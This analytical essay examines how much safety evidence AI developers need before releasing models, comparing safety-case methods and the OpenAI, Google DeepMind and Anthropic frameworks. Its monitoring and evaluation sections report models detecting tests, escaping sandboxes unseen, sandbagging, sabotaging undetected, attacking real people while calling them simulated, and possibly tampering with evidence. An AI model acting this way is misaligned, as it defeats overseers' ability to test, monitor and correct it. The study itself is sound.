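In the sketch, the objective stays the same as models improve, but the argument no longer holds once a model's improvement exceeds the buffer. The buffer covers a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and some further training. Even in older industries, it is uncertain how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they make systems safer, although most practitioners consider them effective.

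### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure how much confidence a safety case deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases and looking for weaknesses in them, to an argument about cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) had drawn up that argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI* as a pattern that developers could adapt to their own models. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, AISI offered the argument as one part of a safety case for some of the models then available.

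The top-level claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it:

- The system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The second of these is stricter than necessary to support the conclusion. A model's risk of novel attacks could be small enough to accept, but a developer who followed the template would have to show that there was no such risk. Some of the difficulty in reaching high confidence therefore comes from the wording.

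Assurance 2.0 starts with the logic of the safety case. The person writing the case breaks each claim into smaller ones until every branch ends in a claim that evidence can support directly, and checks that the smaller claims, if all true, would establish the larger one. If they would, any remaining doubt is about the claims that rest directly on evidence.

Someone then has to estimate how likely each of those final claims is to be true. Some concern future events, for which there may be no track record. In the Delphi method, an established technique, experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with large language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce and the reasoning easier to inspect. The estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, in which case their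 agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues recommend the technique only for further investigation.

The method also makes doubts a formal part of the argument. A "defeater" is a reason to think that a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it. In the cyber argument, for example, testers might have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. Since developers have blind spots about their own systems, Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to look for defeaters with the explicit goal of breaking the argument. The developer can then refute a defeater with new evidence, change the system, or rewrite the safety case. Some doubts will remain, and the safety case has to justify accepting them.

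Barrett and colleagues prioritize defeaters, or doubts about the argument, by how far each could lower confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove valid, and how much work it would take to resolve. A doubt that could invalidate the whole argument and takes a day to resolve should come before one that might change confidence by a fraction of a percent and takes a month.

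Finally, they combined the estimates for a small fragment of the argument with only seven components. They used two formulas, in which p is the probability that a component holds:

Product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Sum of doubts: confidence = 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

The product assumes that the components fail independently, while the sum gives a minimum that holds whether or not they do. By either formula, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. If the developer were 95% sure of each one, the product would be about 70%.

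The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the stakes rise. To reach 99.9% confidence overall, the developer would need about 99.986% in each of the seven components, or roughly one error in 7,000. An argument with 70 components would need about 99.93% in each just to reach 95% overall. Developers of more capable models may well need both higher confidence and a longer argument. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would struggle to justify even the 99.3%, especially for claims about the future.

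They caution that this result applies to arguments in which every component has to hold. If a claim instead has two independent lines of support, each with a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But lines of support in AI safety arguments often share assumptions. If both rely on the model behaving in tests as it would in use, both could fail if that assumption is wrong.

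Barrett and colleagues still recommend the method as capabilities grow, because searching for doubts improves a safety case even when the final percentage isn't credible. They also write that for less dangerous systems, lower confidence can justify "commensurately lower, but still appropriate, safety assurance effort". This scaling gives a developer a reason to classify its system as less dangerous.

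The cyber argument has become outdated faster than the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that by July 2026, AI had increased the number of vulnerabilities people found in some critical software more than tenfold. The developer of a model with that ability could hardly argue that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The developer would have to argue from safeguards or the model's trustworthiness, and AISI considered those kinds of argument the least ready.

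### Release criteria in US and Singapore guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It advises organisations to manage their highest risks most thoroughly, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. According to Casper and Mindermann, the framework also calls for minimum performance levels, and for a review of risk and capability thresholds before an explicit decision on whether to deploy. An organisation that sets generous limits could therefore satisfy the framework with weak evidence. In its drafts on the misuse of foundation models, from July 2024 and January 2025, NIST asks developers to make safeguards proportionate to a model's misuse risk, but this does not require greater confidence that the safeguards work when the risk is higher.

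The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting that the Singaporean government convened, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its main report sets research priorities, and a companion report covers AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. The companion report ties safety evidence to risk most clearly in its principle of "validated deployment". Under this principle, tests and release criteria for agents should be "calibrated to their level of autonomy", to the sensitivity of the setting, and to the range of things they can do.

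This clause scales both the testing and the conditions for release. The criteria could include a required level of confidence, but the principle doesn't require one. It does account for how people use a model, which capability thresholds usually don't. The same model might need a light check before drafting a shop's emails and a much heavier one before moving money for a bank. But the principle doesn't explain how to weigh its factors, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a highly autonomous agent in a harmless setting needs more evidence than a closely supervised one in a hospital.

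The report divides the work of judging an agent among three parties. The developer builds the tests and grading methods. The deployer, the organisation that wants to use the agent, sets the criteria and decides how much autonomy to grant. Third-party evaluators independently verify that the agent meets those criteria. Their degree of independence does not change with how dangerous the agent is.

Casper and Mindermann compare the principle with a Chinese framework that classifies systems by the importance of the setting, the system's intelligence and the scale of deployment. The Singapore wording omits scale, which matters for evidence. If an agent fails once in a million tasks, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day should expect a failure about every three years, while one that runs 100 million a day should expect 100 failures daily.

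The companion report also rejects one-time approval of agents, because an agent's memory and surroundings change after release. It describes an approach from Amazon's cloud business in which an agent starts under mandatory human oversight, gains autonomy in stages and automatically loses some of it when a security problem appears. The report also warns that as agents become more autonomous and general, they need more oversight and become harder to verify.

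### When stronger models weaken the evidence

Requiring stronger safety evidence when the stakes are higher assumes that developers can produce it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review chaired by Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Governments risk adopting rules that prove useless or harmful if they act early, and risk leaving people unprotected if they wait. Placing the burden of proof on developers eases the dilemma, because missing evidence then delays a release instead of a rule. But it doesn't produce the evidence sooner, and it can't help if the evidence becomes less reliable as models improve.

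AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving system are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs of one pre-release test whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

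Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. If the runs are independent and typical of real use, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If the model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of the runs, and the reviewer ignores those, the remaining 40 runs support the same confidence only for a misbehaviour rate below about 7%. That is a pessimistic reading, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it, and behave as it would have anyway. But a reviewer who doesn't know how often that happens can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

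In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) wants developers to report how test awareness changes behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. Test results would still be good evidence if a model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, but if it behaved much better under suspicion, good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

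Another reply is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at a frontier AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The models couldn't reliably tell the simulated work from real use. This is encouraging, but the four included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which are well behind the models of late 2026. Evaluators would have to show that each new model can't tell the difference either.

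Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examine the problem of a model behaving badly because it thinks its situation is simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the test, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

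That advice makes failed tests more useful, but it can't restore the value of passed ones. A model's suspicion that it is being tested could plausibly explain its good conduct, but it is a poor excuse for an attack. A regulator who has to show danger can therefore still use such tests to block a release, while a developer who has to show safety gets less from them. The scientists' letters propose placing the burden of proof on developers, whose evidence this problem weakens more.

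Developers who can't learn enough before release could rely more on monitoring the system in use, a shift Bloomfield and Rushby also favour. But the evidence from monitoring is weakening too. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight could degrade. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

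One of those properties is that models reason in writing that a monitor can read. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Models have also become better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

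AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a system can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the model could do rather than how often it would escape in ordinary use.

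The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring still works where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. A developer could still build a safety case on monitoring by limiting the model to settings where any serious harm would require such conspicuous steps. The developer would then have to show that no shorter route exists, and repeat this for each more capable model.

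## The Seoul commitments and the company frameworks that followed

AISI's researchers recommended safety cases partly as a way for companies to keep promises they had already made. On 21 May 2024, for the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the following summit, in France. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses:

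- **I.** Companies assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider how well their safeguards work and, again as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.
- **II.** They set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close each model is.
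- **III.** They describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds.
- **IV.** They continue past a threshold "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below" it. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, they don't develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V and VI.** They keep improving these methods, and assign staff and resources to them.
- **VII.** They report publicly on all of this, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.
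- **VIII.** They explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The commitments require a limit on risk but specify little about how sure a company must be of staying under it. Under clause IV, a company can proceed whether it thinks its remaining risk is probably below the threshold or is 99.9% sure of it. The company makes that assessment itself. It also sets the threshold, with "input from trusted actors" that may include its home government.

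Under the first half of clause IV, a company that doesn't know whether its safeguards work must wait, because it can't honestly assess that the risk is below the threshold. But the promise to abandon a model applies only when safeguards "cannot" keep the risk down, and the company doesn't know that either. It could keep working on the safeguards indefinitely without having to give up the model.

Signatories may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by other factors. The choice matters because a filter on a model that knows how to make a biological weapon can reduce the risk but does not remove the knowledge. A company that uses capability thresholds will therefore cross them as its models improve, and must then decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk "adequately," a term the commitments do not define.

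### What the published policies contain

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten came from the original signatories, and the other two from Magic and NVIDIA. Its list doesn't include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai, all of which signed in May 2024.

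| Feature | Policies with it, of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
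| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that aim to draw out a model's full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Four companies set no conditions for halting development, though all four had signed the promise not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds. The least common feature is also the most relevant to the evidence, because thresholds work only if the tests don't miss a capability.

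METR's nine features do not include a required level of confidence. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the other companies, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark gives a clear pass mark, but someone still has to show that a model that passes is safe in use.

Some of these policies have changed since December 2025, and Anthropic has rewritten its own. Laws in California and the EU now require large developers to publish such frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are useful to compare because both released or tested models near their highest thresholds in 2026.

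### OpenAI's standard

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and was still applying the second version (2025) in September 2026. The second version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Models that reach High in biology or cybersecurity need safeguards before release. Models that reach Critical also need safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would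 meet a Critical standard.

At both the High and Critical levels, OpenAI considers safeguards enough when they "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards meet this standard. This improves on the Seoul text by referring to both the remaining risk and confidence about it, but OpenAI quantifies neither. From High to Critical, the safeguards become stricter and apply earlier, but the required confidence doesn't rise. A scaling clause in a footnote applies only to attention, saying that the most severe risks should receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude".

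In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the new version had stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The AI Lab Watch newsletter disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objecting that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises to choose a measure and a minimum score for each safeguard, and its suggested measures include how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals). But it gives no minimum scores, so an outsider can't tell in advance what result would block a release.

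The first version of OpenAI's framework had a rule that was easier to check. OpenAI said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. The second version dropped that level. It also stopped repeating the capability tests on a model with its safeguards on, which OpenAI now calls a "flawed approach". OpenAI had a reasonable case for this change, since those tests reveal little about safeguards such as monitoring users' accounts. The replacement can draw on better evidence, but it depends more on the judgement of whoever weighs that evidence.

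That person is ultimately OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates. Company leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations, and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts test a model or its safeguards when OpenAI thinks testing is worthwhile and can find suitable testers. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses these risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

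OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, goes further in addressing uncertainty. It calls for safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk" and for "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't specify how large those margins should be. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Uncertainty about what a model can do therefore leads to stricter safeguards, but OpenAI has no equally firm rule for uncertainty about whether the safeguards work.

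### The first model at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It was also dealing with the consequences of an unreleased OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

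OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that ties safeguards to assessed capability has this problem, because underestimating the capability also makes the safeguards too weak.

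In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend. It had already paused some training for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, until it had more of this evidence. OpenAI thus required stricter evidence as capability rose, and accepted delays to obtain it. It restarted the run on 28 August, but didn't publish how much evidence would be enough to do so.

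Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical, and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

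These are large improvements, but they compare Astra with an older model, not with a limit on risk. The share of jailbreak requests that got past the model's refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If Astra could help a successful attacker do ten times as much damage, the expected harm would still roughly double, assuming the same number of attempts and equally effective safeguards elsewhere. OpenAI added other protections, including stronger monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities. But its announcement did not give a figure for the risk that remained after all of them, which "sufficiently minimize" calls for.

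When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI gave more weight to its finding that Astra was less likely to break safety rules.

The second version of the Preparedness Framework says OpenAI expects to update it before any of its models reaches Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI released Astra 16 days later under the existing thresholds. It had also continued smaller-scale work during the partial pause. Whether OpenAI met its promise to halt development depends on whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI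 itself judged.

OpenAI has since proposed a more demanding approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases arrive only at release. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the proposal.

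### Google DeepMind's standard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and models that act against their developers' intentions. For example, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps low- to medium-resourced attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

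The 2026 update added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not yet critical. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one triggers a "proportionate assessment and mitigation process". The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. As at OpenAI, a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. The new levels make the increase in safeguards more gradual and give Google DeepMind a reason to gather evidence before a model's risks become critical.

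Google DeepMind (2025) describes the framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity", with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The second phrase sets the condition for proceeding, but "acceptability" is as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently". It also describes a limit on risk without specifying how sure anyone must be that the model is within it.

Google DeepMind gives its internal reviewers a stronger formal role than OpenAI does, where the comparable group only advises. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, a designated internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case before any broad deployment. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants the release, but the reviewers are still part of the company that would profit from it.

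Google applied the framework to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, in autumn 2026. It initially withheld the model from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's usefulness for weapons of mass destruction against both the critical and tracked levels. It also covers independent testing and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed, which matters for Argon in particular because AISI found signs of test awareness in it.

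Restricting access can make a standard of evidence easier to meet without lowering it. A developer that releases a model only to vetted users has to show that those users are trustworthy and that others can't get access, but not that its safeguards would withstand any criminal online. OpenAI's framework accepts the same kind of argument, and OpenAI used it for Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

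### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay "more protective" than the other developer. Fortune noted that the policy could extend even to a critical-risk model, so OpenAI could lower its requirements just as the most capable models arrive.

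OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. An attacker whom OpenAI turned away could use the other model, so strict filters would inconvenience legitimate users while preventing few attacks.

This reasoning is plausible for misuse if the rival's model is about as capable. It is much weaker for a model that causes harm on its own, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers AI self-improvement, where loss of control is a central worry. The condition about overall risk should prevent the clause from applying there, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

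Ziosi and colleagues' warning about shifting baselines applies here too. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and ten other companies relax their safeguards in response, each adding 0.1 percentage points. Each could describe its own contribution as small, yet together they would roughly double the risk. The promise to remain more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective.

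Competitors' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to announce publicly when it formally lowers its requirements, but the framework doesn't promise an announcement when the group makes this ordinary judgement. OpenAI's announcements about Astra are based on the strength of its safeguards, not on what rivals had done.

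Google DeepMind's framework contains a related caveat. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the framework's security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. This is a reason to want common rules, but a company under pressure could also use it to justify doing less on its own.

By December 2026, OpenAI was arguing for rules that would bind all developers, on the grounds that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, describes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety improved, and at each one developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first proposed check concerns how well people can monitor a model,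 but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

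## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first framework, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The first version listed the safeguards required at each level of danger. The latest version calls for a "strong argument" that a model won't cause a catastrophe, and leaves most of the details to whoever makes it.

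### From safety levels to an affirmative case

The 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with specific controls for each. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels", in the words of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The 2023 policy didn't quantify "acceptable", but it required staff to test models every three months and leave a sixfold buffer in effective computing power before the next ASL.

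That buffer was a numerical safety margin, and Anthropic struggled to apply it. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, because it lacked techniques for confidently predicting how abilities would grow. Some tests also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step, and one round of testing finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

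In October 2024, Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic replaced tests chosen beforehand with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. Capability Reports collected evidence about what a model could do, and Safeguards Reports covered its protections. Anthropic reasoned that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warrants. The change let staff use better evidence as it appeared, but it replaced a stated margin with one that the company judged case by case.

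In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case on misalignment, identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing unintended goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them. Below that threshold, Anthropic could rely on the model's inability to do such work.

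Anthropic began publishing sabotage risk reports before its policy required them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act autonomously in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold" was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It handled this doubt cautiously by publishing a sabotage report on the model anyway, thereby producing much of the evidence that crossing the threshold would have required.

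Fourteen days later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. The new research threshold was closer to the higher of the two old ones. It applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

### What counts as a strong argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps that structure and sets out plans and recommendations for four capability thresholds.

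| What the AI can do | Recommended to every frontier developer | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | A strong argument covering well-resourced groups, with similar measures "to a higher standard" | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
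| Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | A strong argument that it won't, which "may initially be relatively simple" | Describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk in public reports |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, especially AI research | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, company insiders and the AI itself, with "very high evidentiary standards" for threats from AI | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, better jailbreak testing and outside review |

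The main change between the first two rows is the strength of the attacker. For known weapons, a developer should show that people can't easily and repeatedly bypass its safeguards, and that opportunistic thieves can't steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). For novel weapons, it should show that even a well-funded team is unlikely to do either. A developer could be 90% sure of both arguments and still follow the wording, because the "higher standard" applies to the safeguards, not to confidence in them.

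The requirements in the sabotage row increase over time. While the danger is only plausible, a developer can argue mainly that its model isn't capable enough. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to combine limits on the model's access, tests of whether the model could carry out sabotage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive. Anthropic still doesn't specify how convincing this evidence must be as a whole.

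Anthropic explicitly raises the standard of evidence only in the last row, and it does so more because of doubts about the evidence's reliability than because of the size of the harm. By this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be good at deception. Anthropic therefore wants developers to consider carefully whether an AI has manipulated key evidence.

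Passing repeated tests is much weaker evidence of safety if a model might tamper with the results. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and uses a test that safe models always pass and unsafe ones pass one time in ten. After three independent passes, that chance falls to about 1 in 9,000. But if there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model could tamper with the results and always pass, it falls only to about 1 in 46. Further tests of the same kind will hardly reduce it, so the reviewer needs evidence that the model had no opportunity to alter.

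### The promises that bind Anthropic

Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and its commitment is weakest for those that call for the strongest evidence. It expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons. For automated research, it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but it could do so and still fall well short of its own recommendation.

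Most of the firm promises in the policy concern procedure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and disclose where it has removed material. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

Some of those goals are still specific enough that a failure to meet them would be clear. One was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that get past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters, and for that method to at least match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run since April. The comparison is a useful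 check on effort, but it can't reveal jailbreaks that both the system and the participants missed.

Anthropic has also made three promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its work as needed while it keeps a significant lead.
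- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a careless competitor close behind Anthropic, the situation it gives as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, Anthropic has no binding duty to produce a strong argument before continuing. The first two promises also don't bind Anthropic when it lacks good evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information. OpenAI's clause on rivals, by contrast, keeps its stricter safeguards in place until OpenAI has confirmed what a rival released. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly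 consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

The older policy promised an acceptable absolute level of risk, whatever other companies did. Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal risk is low. If it does so while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. The extra approval is a sensible safeguard because a company that wants to continue could abuse this argument more easily than any other.

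### Who decides whether the argument is strong

Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing reviewers.

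Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company must show them nearly everything. They can publish their disagreements but can't block a release. As another check, at least 200 employees must receive each report in full. Before July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received it. A third party also reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

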